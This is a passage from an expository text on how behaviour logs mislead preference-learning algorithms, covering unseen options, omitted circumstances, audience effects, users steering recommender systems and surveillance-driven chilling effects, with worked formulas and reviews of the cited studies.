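Chen and colleagues gave every player a flexibility score in each game. For League of Legends they sorted the characters into 21 play styles and worked out what share of matches the player had spent on each. They averaged the gaps between the largest share and all 21 shares, and subtracted the result from 1. Since the shares add up to 1, this simplifies to

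flexibility = 1 − (share of the favourite style) + 1/21

The score depends on how often people use their favourite style, not on how many styles they can play. Someone who always plays one style scores 0.05, and someone who plays all 21 equally scores 1. A player who uses a favourite style in 40% of matches scores 0.65, whether the other matches involve two styles or twenty.

The two games did reward different behaviour. More flexible players won less often in League of Legends and more often in Teamfight Tactics. The differences were small, though. If the scores entered the regressions unscaled, an even spread of styles is associated with a win rate about 1 percentage point lower than a single style in League of Legends and about 3 points higher in Teamfight Tactics. It would not be surprising if League of Legends players ignored such a small incentive.

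Players who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other. In models that predicted a player's flexibility in either game, their flexibility in the other game mattered more than their win rate in the game being predicted. But flexibility carried over only partly. Even the best models, which also used playing time, skill and other information, explained only 22% of the variation in flexibility in League of Legends and 46% in Teamfight Tactics. A simple linear model explained just 2% for League of Legends.

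The best players, from ranks that hold less than 1% of all players, adapted more than others to the game in which the researchers had found them, but they did not adapt fully to the other game. Top League of Legends players were slightly less flexible in Teamfight Tactics than ordinary League of Legends players, even though flexibility is an advantage there.

These findings matter for inverse reinforcement learning because a log of one game cannot separate a taste from an incentive. Let t be how much a player enjoys variety for its own sake, c how much they care about each percentage point of win rate, and g the number of points they gain by varying their style. The utility of varying, compared with sticking to a favourite, is then

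D = t + c · g

Suppose g is −1 in League of Legends and +3 in Teamfight Tactics, and a League of Legends log gives D = −0.5. The player may dislike variety (t = −0.5, c = 0) or may just want to win (t = 0, c = 0.5). A Teamfight Tactics log would distinguish these explanations, since D would be −0.5 under the first and 1.5 under the second. This works only if t and c are the same in both games and the player knows which choices help them win. The partial carry-over that Chen and colleagues found gives some support for a stable taste, but not enough to treat t as a constant.

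The study compared the same people across both games, but they were not typical. All of them had played both games a good deal, and the researchers deliberately included many top players. The games were also similar, both competitive and from the same company, and flexibility of style is not itself a value. How people play a game may be much weaker evidence of how they treat a sick relative than of how they play a similar game.

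### Options that people never saw

Even in a logged setting, a choice is informative only in comparison with the options the person passed over. If the person never saw or considered an option, not choosing it is no evidence of dislike.

Suppose that viewers of a streaming service like documentaries and thrillers equally, so they choose each half the time when the service shows both. It shows thrillers on all 1,000 visits but documentaries on only 100. Viewers pick a documentary on 50 of those 100 visits and a thriller on the remaining 950 visits. A learning algorithm that treats both as always available estimates the odds of choosing a documentary over a thriller as 1 to 19. With β set to 1 in the logistic rule, it estimates a documentary's value as 2.9 units below a thriller's, when the true difference is zero.

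If the log contains only what people watched, the learner can't detect the mistake. Documentaries account for 5% of the choices, which could mean that viewers saw them on every visit and chose them 5% of the time, that they saw them on 5% of visits and chose them every time, or anything in between. If the service never shows documentaries, the log contains none, and the best-fitting utility for them is minus infinity. With more visits, the learner becomes more confident that viewers dislike documentaries, even though they never had the chance to choose one.

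With a log of what appeared on the screen, the learner could look only at the 100 visits on which both were available, and would find an even split. But services often decide what to show by predicting what each viewer will like. If the 100 visits all came from people who already watched documentaries, the even split would describe only those people, not the whole audience. If the log includes the chance that each option appeared, an analyst can weight the choices to compensate, but weighting can't correct for an option that never appeared.

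People may not notice an option even when it is on the screen or shelf in front of them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

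The error comes from the denominator of the logistic rule. Written out in full, the probability that a person makes choice c from a set of options C is

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′))

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If C contains only the flashy packet, the shopper buys it with probability 1 under any reward function, so the purchase tells the robot nothing. If the robot adds the cheap packet to C, the purchase becomes likely only under reward functions that favour the flashy one.

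Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong choice set, using simulated people in small grid worlds. Each simulated person chose the best route to a goal from their own set of routes, across squares that contained varying amounts of lava. The robot saw the chosen route, assumed it came from a different set, inferred a reward function and used that function to plan its own route. Freedman and colleagues then compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the person's real set. The difference, called regret, is larger when the wrong set does more harm.

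Freedman and colleagues found that a robot that was wrong about which options a person had usually still ended up with an equally good plan, so the median regret was zero for every kind of error they tried. The average regret was also close to zero when the person had the best route available and the robot's set of options was larger or smaller than the person's. They prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is as likely to be the robot's as the person's. The second condition is unlikely to hold for records of behaviour. Few people look at a whole catalogue, so a learner that works from one will usually assume too many options.

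The worst errors occurred when the person lacked the best route and also had routes missing from the robot's set. Regret then averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case. For example, the person might choose the less bad of two terrible routes, while the robot's set contained that route and several better ones. Because the person chose none of the better routes, the robot inferred that they wanted a long walk through lava, when they wanted the opposite.

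Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming a large choice set, because the robot is then more likely to know about options worse than the one chosen. With the terrible routes, the larger set led the robot to a less extreme mistake. A larger set would not help with the peanut shopper. They noticed only one packet, so the robot's larger set contains nothing worse, and the robot still infers the opposite of what they prefer. Many recorded choices may be like this, with a person taking the only option they noticed.

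A robot can tell that its set of options is wrong when someone chooses an option outside it, but it gets no such signal when the set includes an option the person never considered. In a further experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected others. This small difference produced a regret of 0.67. These are toy worlds in which each simulated person makes a single choice, so the figures do not carry over to real records, but the reversal follows from the formula and could happen in any real record.

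### Circumstances missing from the log

A log may include the options a person had but not the reason for their choice. Someone who turns down every evening invitation because a parent is ill at home will look unsociable if the log omits the illness.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the readings. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning will infer from this dataset that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, choosing B at odds of 3 to 1 looks like a mild preference for B of 1.1 units, which doctors follow inconsistently. In fact, doctors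 strongly prefer A for patients with low blood pressure and B for the others, and they always act on these preferences.

The data could mean that the doctors decided poorly or that the dataset omits information they had. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors decided well, and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the recorded decisions appear near-optimal. They do not try to recover the information itself.

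Their method has two phases. It begins with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which finds one reward function r̄(x, a) for all episodes, where x is the recorded situation, a is the action and an episode might be one patient's stay in hospital. It then freezes this function and adds adjustments for each episode:

r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κₖ(x) · zₖ,ₐ

Each κₖ(x) is 1 at one point among the recorded situations and falls towards 0 with distance from that point. The number zₖ,ₐ raises or lowers the reward for action a near that point, in that episode only. The method fits the z's to the recorded actions but penalises their size, so they stay near zero wherever the shared reward already explains what people did. In the blood-pressure example, the shared reward is higher for B, so the z's have to shift the reward towards A for patients with low blood pressure. Without the penalty, the z's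 could encode everything that happened in an episode and so fit any behaviour. The final measure is the total size of the z's, averaged over episodes.

Benac and colleagues tried this on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated agent had to turn left or right at certain places according to a hidden variable, and the learner's data included only the agent's position. In the cancer simulator, the agent decided each month whether to give chemotherapy, and the researchers hid some of the measurements from the learner. The intensive-care data came from 1,684 real stays by patients with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital, where clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table gives the share of actions each method matched. For navigation, it counts only actions at the turns.

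| Test | What the learner saw | Ordinary method | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden variable | position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden variables | position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
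| Cancer simulator | time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The gains in accuracy are not very strong evidence, because the method fits the adjustments to the same actions that it then has to match. In the intensive-care test, it had 120 adjustments available for each stay, but stays averaged only about 60 recorded decisions. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. In navigation, adding a second turn did not change the size when the same hidden variable governed both turns, but adding a second hidden variable more than doubled it. The adjustments also grew as the researchers hid more of the cancer measurements. In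 the intensive-care data, giving the learner extra variables that hardly predicted treatment left the size almost unchanged, while giving it all the recorded variables cut the size by more than half.

Benac and colleagues knew what was missing in their simulations because they had hidden it themselves, but nobody knows what is missing from the full intensive-care record. The remaining 5.63 could reflect things clinicians saw at the bedside, mistakes, or disagreements between clinicians about the best treatment. The method counts all of these as missing information because it assumes that the experts acted near-optimally. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for trained clinicians in their own field, but it is much harder to defend for people scrolling through a phone late at night. If some of their choices were mistakes, the method will overstate how much the log leaves out.

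The method can also miss a gap, because it relies on cases in which people made different choices in situations that look the same in the log. If every patient in the dataset had low blood pressure, doctors would always choose Treatment A, and their decisions would look consistent. The adjustments would be close to zero, and the learner would rate A as the better treatment for everyone.

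## Behaviour shaped by audiences and by the recording system

Logs also tend to omit who the person thought was watching. People may give more to charity, swear less or voice a different opinion when they expect others to see what they do, a change called an audience effect. The acts that others can see are often the ones recorded. A learner that ignores audience effects will infer that people want whatever their audience rewards.

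### Private value and approval

Suppose an act serves two ends, one private and one social. The utility of doing it, compared with not doing it, is then

D = v + s · a

Here v is what the act would be worth to the person if nobody found out, s is its visibility (the chance that others see it), and a is the approval the person expects if others see it. a is in the same units as v and is negative if the person expects disapproval.

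Suppose a club asks its members to help clean the hall on Saturday. The secretary reads the volunteers' names aloud at the next meeting, so s = 1, and 73% of members volunteer. With β set to 1 in the logistic rule, D is 1. The members may like cleaning and not care about approval (v = 1, a = 0), or they may dislike cleaning and want to look helpful (v = −1, a = 2). Records from more Saturdays would make the estimate of D more precise, but they wouldn't separate its two parts.

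Now suppose the secretary tosses a coin to decide whether to read out the names, and announces this in advance. Visibility falls to 0.5, and the share of volunteers falls to 50%, so D is 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

a = (1 − 0) / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and v = 1 − 2 = −1

If nobody could find out who had volunteered, only 27% would volunteer. The same algebra separated a taste for variety from a wish to win in the two Riot games, and it needs similar assumptions here. Private value and expected approval must be the same at both levels of visibility, and the learner must know those levels.

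Even a learner that knows only which setting was more visible can infer from the rise in D that approval is positive, and therefore that v is no higher than the lower D. For the club, this means members do not, on balance, want to clean the hall. An unknown β scales v and a by the same factor, so it does not change either sign.

In real records, private value often differs between settings because people choose where to do things. Someone who posts one opinion under their own name and another under a pseudonym may hold both and have sorted them by topic. The coin toss avoids this problem because the same members face the same request, but platforms rarely vary visibility at random.

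The approval people expect for an act can also change with how visible it is. In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2006 economic model of generous behaviour, people care about the good cause, any material reward and what their act leads others to think of them. Observers try to infer which of these motives led to the act. If everyone knows that giving is on display, observers may suspect that donors mainly want to look good, and give them less credit.

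Suppose club members expect approval worth 3 when they have an even chance of being named, but only 2 when they are sure to be named. If v is still −1, D is 0.5 at the lower visibility and 1 at the higher. A learner that assumes constant approval will calculate a = 1 and v = 0, which wrongly implies that members are indifferent to a job they would rather avoid.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, which is misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In the formula, this happens when v and s · a have opposite signs and s · a is larger in magnitude. Kuran distinguishes three sources of utility: the outcome, one's reputation and speaking one's mind. One person's statement hardly affects national policy, so the speaker weighs only reputation against the comfort of being honest. For a political post, v is therefore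 the value of saying what one thinks. It may be small even for someone who cares a great deal about the policy, so mild pressure can reverse what they say in public.

How far people shift their stated opinions towards their neighbours' may depend on how varied those neighbours' opinions are. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* (Brown, Lewandowsky and Huang, 2022) models people who dislike departing from their own attitude but also dislike seeming extreme among their neighbours. In one example, Alison's private attitude centres on 0.3 on a scale from 0 (left-wing) to 1 (right-wing). Her eight nearest neighbours all express views to the right of centre, clustered around 0.7. If Alison said 0.3, she would be among the most liberal few per cent of her neighbourhood. Her best compromise is to express 0.48, and a learner trained on her posts would classify her as a centrist.

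Extremeness in this model depends on rank, not distance from the average. Someone who uses 120 units of energy a month probably feels wasteful if the neighbours use 90, 100 and 110, but less so if they use 20, 100 and 180, although the average is 100 in both cases. A learner therefore can't correct Alison's posts by shifting them away from the local average by a fixed proportion. If her neighbours all held almost the same view, far from hers, a small move towards them would make her posts less honest and still leave her looking extreme, so she might as well say what she thinks.

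In Brown and colleagues' simulation, people who could change neighbours moved towards others like themselves, and those with extreme attitudes then expressed them more freely. A record of that network would show opinions becoming more extreme even though nobody's private attitude had changed, and the later, more extreme posts would reflect those attitudes more accurately. The model is meant to reproduce broad patterns, not to fit particular data, so Alison's 0.48 illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate how much real people adjust the attitudes they express.

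### Likes, outrage and extreme opinions

Social media make approval easy to count, so researchers can test whether people respond to it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They defined moral outrage as a feeling such as anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets labelled for outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

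In both groups, users who received more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis adjusted for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had, how well their other tweets did and how much outrage they had expressed in the past week. When feedback on outrage doubled, later outrage rose by 2–3%. If outrage is a small share of someone's tweets, this increase adds only 0.02 to 0.03 units to its apparent utility in the logistic rule, compared with the 3.0 units that selective posting added in the quarrel example.

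The effect of recent feedback was weaker for users who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had made larger adjustments early on and had less left to learn. If so, much of the distortion is already part of how long-standing users normally tweet, and day-to-day comparisons will miss it.

The Twitter data cannot show that approval caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from what they took to be a new social network. Half of the participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, and the other half saw none. In each of 30 rounds, participants then chose whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

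On their first choice, before receiving any likes, participants who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went on. In the second, participants with the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those, so people can learn restraint from an audience as well as outrage.

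These participants were choosing between other people's tweets and had a reason to care only about likes, so their private values hardly mattered. The experiments show that people soon learn what an audience rewards, but not how far they would depart from their own opinions to get those rewards. On Twitter, users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for their own ideology. This is consistent with people copying their networks, but people who like expressing outrage may also seek out such networks.

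The outrage people express can differ from the outrage they feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users, just after they had tweeted, how outraged they were, and compared their answers with observers' judgements of the tweets. The observers inferred more intense outrage than the users reported. A learner that relies on observers to label emotions could therefore add the observers' error to the distortion from users writing for an audience.

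A platform's design also affects which reactions authors see. Many platforms show a count of likes but not of dislikes. Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll (2023) simulated the consequences in *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression*. Each simulated author posts repeatedly, each time choosing one of five positions on a political scale, and has 50 contacts spread evenly over the same positions. Contacts are more likely to like a message close to their own position and to dislike one far from it. The author keeps a score for each position, updates it after each post, and uses the logistic rule to choose positions with higher scores more often.

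The model's formulas and main settings give the average reactions to a single post:

| Buttons available | Post in the centre | Post at either extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Like only | 18 likes | 14 likes |
| Like and dislike | 18 likes, 2 dislikes | 14 likes, 13 dislikes |

Authors have a modest reason to prefer the centre when they see only likes, and a strong one when they also see dislikes. At first the authors post at random, so 40% of their posts are at the two extremes. After 20 rounds this share falls to 29% with likes only and 10% with both buttons.

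These simulated authors privately value every position equally and come to favour some only because of feedback. A learner that applied the logistic rule to their posts would still attribute political preferences to them, and those preferences would depend on which buttons the platform offered.

The size of the difference depends on the assumption that contacts are evenly spread. An author whose contacts are all at one extreme would get few dislikes for posting there. Konovalova and colleagues examined the retweets of 633 Spanish politicians to check how people react to one another's views. The politicians were less likely to retweet a message the further it was from their own position. This fits the model, but politicians retweet in public, and may do so as much out of party loyalty as agreement.

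### Silence among people who feel outnumbered

People who expect disapproval can also say nothing. If silence is worth zero, a person speaks only when v + s · a is above zero. Someone who feels outnumbered expects a to be negative, so they speak only if they strongly want to. The record then understates how many people hold the view and overstates how strongly its typical holder feels about it.

People who think they are in the minority may speak less, which makes their view look rarer and silences others who share it. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process a spiral of silence. Suppose 80 of a forum's 100 members favour a plan and 20 oppose it, and all the opponents speak up. If half of the supporters also speak, the plan appears to have 67% support. If some supporters take this as a sign that support is fading, and only a quarter still speak, apparent support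 falls to 50%. If only an eighth then speak, it falls to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Vilone and Polizzi (2024), in *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system*, simulated how a vocal minority can distort perceptions of what people believe. Their first model has 5,000 agents in a network where a few agents have far more connections than the rest. Members of the minority always express their own opinion. Every other agent has its own fixed probability of expressing its opinion, and otherwise repeats the majority opinion among its neighbours.

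In one version, about 18% of agents belonged to the minority. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average private opinion was around 0.67, but the average opinion that agents saw their neighbours express was slightly below 0.2, so a view that more than 80% of agents held looked as if about 60% held it. Most of this gap arose because agents expressed opinions they did not hold, and only a small part came from the arrangement of the network.

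The size of this gap depends on the model's rules. The average member of the majority repeats its neighbours' opinion about half the time, and real people may conform less than that. In the first model, agents who conform still speak. Vilone and Polizzi then let agents stay silent as well, and concluded that silence was the main source of misperception. In this version, a few well-connected agents quickly drove most of the others to stop disclosing their beliefs.

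Conformity and silence require different corrections. When someone conforms, the record contains an opinion they do not hold, and their less visible behaviour could reveal what they actually think. Someone who stays silent because of their opinion leaves no entry to correct, and their opinion is missing not at random.

Whether people keep quiet depends on how much disapproval they expect. Users who greatly overestimate how many others are hostile, as the Americans in the Reddit surveys did, may therefore stay silent even where most people would have agreed with them.

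### Clicks meant for the recommender

Some behaviour is aimed at the system that records it. A recommender system uses a person's past behaviour to choose which songs, videos or posts to show them, so a click can be both a choice and an instruction. The formula then needs a third term:

D = v + s · a + f

where f is the value of the change that the person expects in later recommendations. Someone might enjoy a cat video but scroll past it to avoid a week of cat videos. In that case v is positive, f is negative and larger, and a learner that ignores f will infer that they dislike cats.

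In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The player picked every song at random, so nothing a participant did affected what came next.

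Before the first session, the researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's music tastes. Before the second session, they told a third that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The remaining third received no such information.

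In the second session, participants who thought that likes mattered more liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, while those who thought that listening time mattered more rated 6.4. Compared with people who had no information, the first group rated 2.9 more songs and the second rated 3.0 fewer. The songs came from the same pool and assignment to the groups was random, so the groups' tastes should have been about the same. A learner that treated each rating as a sign of interest in music would infer that the first group cared almost twice as much as the second.

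The promise of personal recommendations also led participants to rate 3.6 more songs and skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. People under 35 responded mainly by skipping, while older people responded mainly by rating songs and clicking other controls. A learner that treated quick skips as dislike could wrongly infer from this that the two age groups differ in taste.

Cen and colleagues argue that the changes in behaviour were not mainly due to participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The instructions about listening time did not mention likes, but people who read them used likes less. The promise of recommendations changed several kinds of behaviour, although it gave no hint about which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

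It is less clear how much of the change was deliberate steering. People who expect recommendations may just pay more attention. If they were steering, the information about the algorithm would probably also matter more to them, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did, which they called surprising. The main measure added likes and dislikes together, so it shows that people sent more signals but not whether those signals were false.

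The evidence of false signals comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant had given a "like" to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted to hear similar bands. Others described leaving songs they enjoyed unrated to avoid a flood of similar ones, or using private browsing to keep some things from affecting their recommendations. According to the survey, 47% of participants adapt their behaviour in this way on the platforms they normally use, but ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share varied widely across 10 separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

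Users can steer a platform's recommendations in ways that benefit both sides but make the record of their behaviour misleading. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a simplified example in which a platform has two pools of content and the user likes some items in each. The user does best by clicking only on the items they like in one pool, so that the platform will recommend from it. The platform also does better than if the user had clicked on everything they liked. But a learner that later inferred the user's preferences from the log would wrongly infer that the user liked nothing in the other pool.

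Steering may also hide what different groups have in common. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a recommender that first shows new users a mixture of videos, then uses what they watched to decide what to recommend, on the assumption that people simply watch what they like. The paper's main example has majority users, minority users and equal amounts of three kinds of video, which we can call majority, mainstream and niche. Majority users enjoy all the majority videos and most mainstream ones. Minority users enjoy most mainstream and most niche videos, but no majority videos.

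Let "most" be 90%. The recommender serves niche videos to anyone who has watched a niche video, and to anyone who has watched neither of the other kinds. Everyone else gets majority videos. In the short first phase, a minority user who watches whatever they like will watch an average of 0.3 mainstream videos and 0.3 niche ones. They have a 26% chance of watching at least one mainstream video and a 74% chance of watching no niche video, so there is a 19% chance that both happen and the recommender misclassifies them as a majority user.

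In the example, each enjoyable video is worth 1 and good recommendations are worth 1.8 to this user. A 19% chance of losing those recommendations means an average loss of 0.35. Skipping all mainstream videos removes the risk and gives up only 0.3 in enjoyment, so the user skips them. Judging by the log, the two groups then seem to have nothing in common, although both enjoy 90% of mainstream videos.

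Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users watch niche videos they don't enjoy. Under the recommendation rule in this example, they would gain nothing from this, because anyone who skips the other two kinds already gets niche videos. But in the researchers' survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% said they acted to influence what the platform would show them, and one described watching videos from the right category to the end even when they weren't interested. About 30% said they would watch more kinds of content if TikTok had a private mode.

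The paper suggests that a recommender could promise users to ignore what they watch in certain categories. Minority users could then watch mainstream videos without risk. But their viewing would be honest because the recommender doesn't use it. If people came to expect other systems to learn from it and act on the result, they might start choosing videos strategically again.

Haupt and colleagues also argue that designers can take explicit feedback, such as likes, at face value, because giving it does not require people to watch something they dislike or skip something they enjoy. The music experiment is evidence against this, since likes and dislikes changed most clearly. Giving a like takes almost no effort, so even a small wish to influence later recommendations can decide whether someone gives one. A like may be good evidence of what a person wants to see next but poor evidence of whether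 they enjoyed what they just saw.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will simply pick the option they like best, perhaps with some random error, rather than try to steer. The music experiment does not rule this out, because it measured average effects rather than how many people changed their behaviour. The two surveys suggest that at least a large minority try to steer, but they rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents all users.

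Users can also influence recommendations on behalf of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommender that explores little, with a majority of users who prefer popular items and a minority who prefer niche ones. If everyone rates honestly, the majority get items they like and the minority get popular items they don't like. Under some conditions, the majority can fix this by agreeing to rate the minority's preferred items highly. Those ratings would reflect support for the minority, so a learner that treated them as personal taste would be wrong about what the majority prefer.

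An individual who knows that a company trains AI models on their conversations has little reason to try to steer a model, because one person's chats have almost no influence on a model trained on millions of conversations. They may still avoid subjects they want to keep private. A large group that agreed to write in a certain way would have more influence. Users of a music service have more reason to steer it, because a like can change their own recommendations within minutes. An assistant that remembers past conversations is closer to a music service, since what the user writes today affects the answers they get tomorrow.

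### Whether public conduct shows what people endorse

Even if a learner could separate what people value privately from what they do for approval, it would still be unclear whether it should discard the latter. People do many things in private that they regret, and their public behaviour may be closer to what they think is right. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* describes expressing indignation as a way to show an audience one's moral commitments, which helps people bond with others who share them. If so, someone who condemns cruelty in public is telling others what they stand for, and a learner that dismisses this as performance will lose evidence about their values.

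People's attempts to influence recommender systems give this objection some support. A listener may leave a guilty pleasure unrated because they don't want similar songs recommended in future. A system that infers values from behaviour might reasonably give that decision more weight than the listener's enjoyment of the song.

But people may also win approval for things that nobody privately endorses. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because they think the others accept it. Suppose everyone in an office dislikes staying late (v = −1) but expects approval worth 2 for it, and everyone can see who stays. D is then 1, and 73% of them stay on any given evening. Each person sees the others staying and concludes that they believe in long hours.

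Counting expressions of approval would not reveal the mistake, because approval is often public too. A colleague may praise people who work late in a meeting because everyone else seems to expect it, while privately thinking they should go home. Even if nobody in the office wanted long hours, a learner that added up the praise would find strong support for them.

The two-visibility method can help here if the learner applies it to the people who give the approval. If they praise late work as warmly in an anonymous staff survey as in meetings, the office probably does value it. If they praise it only in meetings, each was only responding to what they thought the others wanted. A learner whose record contains only the meetings cannot make this comparison.

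## Private behaviour that the record lacks

Staff who praise overtime in meetings may complain about it to their partners at home. A learner could infer far more about their values from the complaint than from the praise, but the complaint probably never enters the record.

### How private acts go missing

Suppose a learner wants to know how many people in a devout town doubt their faith. One woman discusses her doubts with her sister on a walk, which leaves no record. Another doubter writes to a friend in an encrypted message, so a record exists but the learner can't read it. A man wants to read an article about atheism but never opens it, because his family shares the computer and could see the browser history. Another woman posts about her doubts at midnight and deletes the post in the morning.

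Whether an act leaves a trace depends mostly on where it happens. A conversation on a walk goes unrecorded whether the sisters discuss God or the price of bread, so the gap in the record need not depend on religious doubt, unless doubters save the subject for walks. Encryption similarly hides every message on a service, pious or not, so any selection happens earlier, when people decide which conversations to have there. Hospitals and companies hold other private records, such as medical files and search logs, and could check a learner's estimate against them.

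A man who doubts his religion avoids an article on atheism because he shares his computer. His avoidance depends directly on his doubt, since someone with no interest in atheism has nothing to avoid. The log is still complete, because he didn't read the article and it shows no visit. The learner goes wrong only if it treats the absence of a visit as a lack of interest.

Deletion also depends on content, because moderators remove posts for what is in them and authors remove posts they regret or fear. Moderators tend to follow written rules, which help an analyst interpret their removals. An author's deletion is harder to interpret. A woman who deletes a post about losing her faith may have decided that she believes after all, or she may have remembered that her employer reads her posts.

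### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

People who refrain from doing something leave no entry in the record, so researchers have to look for a drop in total entries. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which revealed large-scale surveillance of the internet. Many people learned at about the same time that the government might be watching, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

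Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, did this with Wikipedia. He took 48 English articles that matched a list of terrorism-related keywords used by the US Department of Homeland Security, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their views each month from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. A slow decline that had nothing to do with Snowden could produce the same figure, so Penney also fitted a line with a break in it:

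views = b₀ + b₁ · (months since the start) + b₂ · (1 from June 2013, 0 before) + b₃ · (months since the break)

Here b₁ is the trend before the disclosures, b₂ is the sudden jump or fall in June 2013, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

One article distorted the totals. The page on Hamas usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during fighting in Gaza. Without that page, the model shows a sudden fall of 24% in June 2013 and a change in trend from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June. Penney subtracts this and estimates the remaining drop at about 10 percentage points.

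Penney also compared the 30 terrorism articles that seemed most sensitive with articles about security agencies. Views of the terrorism articles fell by 26% and views of the agency articles by 19%, or by 25% and 7% after a correction for similarity between neighbouring months. Only the falls for the terrorism articles were statistically significant. But Penney tested each group separately, and a significant fall in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

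To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney takes this as a sign that people would avoid the topics. The rating was higher than those for his other questions but below the scale's midpoint of 3.

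The most detailed criticism came from a lawsuit over NSA surveillance, in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, relied on Penney's analysis. The US Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that readership of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013, and argued that the disclosures could not have caused those declines. An early peak doesn't rule out a later effect, because an article can peak with a news story in February and still lose more readers in June.

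Salzberg's more serious objection is to the break itself. Penney assumed that any change happened in June 2013. When Salzberg moved the assumed break to May, before the disclosures, the model appeared to show a reversal there too. Views of the articles on jihad and ammonium nitrate had risen at the time of the Boston Marathon bombing in April, and that interest would have faded by summer even without surveillance. The comparison articles are a poor guide to what the terrorism articles would otherwise have done, because their views were flat or falling before June 2013 while views of the terrorism articles were rising.

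Salzberg also reports that views between 2015 and 2018 often matched the peak months before the disclosures, which would count against a lasting effect. However, his later figures include visits from phones. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, the Signpost, praises Penney's care with methods but notes that his counts cover only desktop visits, at a time when readers were moving to phones. This difference makes Salzberg's comparison unfair to Penney. The move to phones could also explain part of the downward trend that Penney found, but it is less likely to explain a sudden fall in one month.

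If surveillance did reduce reading by 10%, a learner using the logistic rule would underestimate the average reader's utility from reading one of these articles by only about 0.1 units, compared with 3.0 units in the quarrel example. But Wikipedia counts page loads, not people, so the same fall could mean that one reader in ten stopped completely while the rest read as much as before. The record would then no longer show the curiosity of those who stopped.

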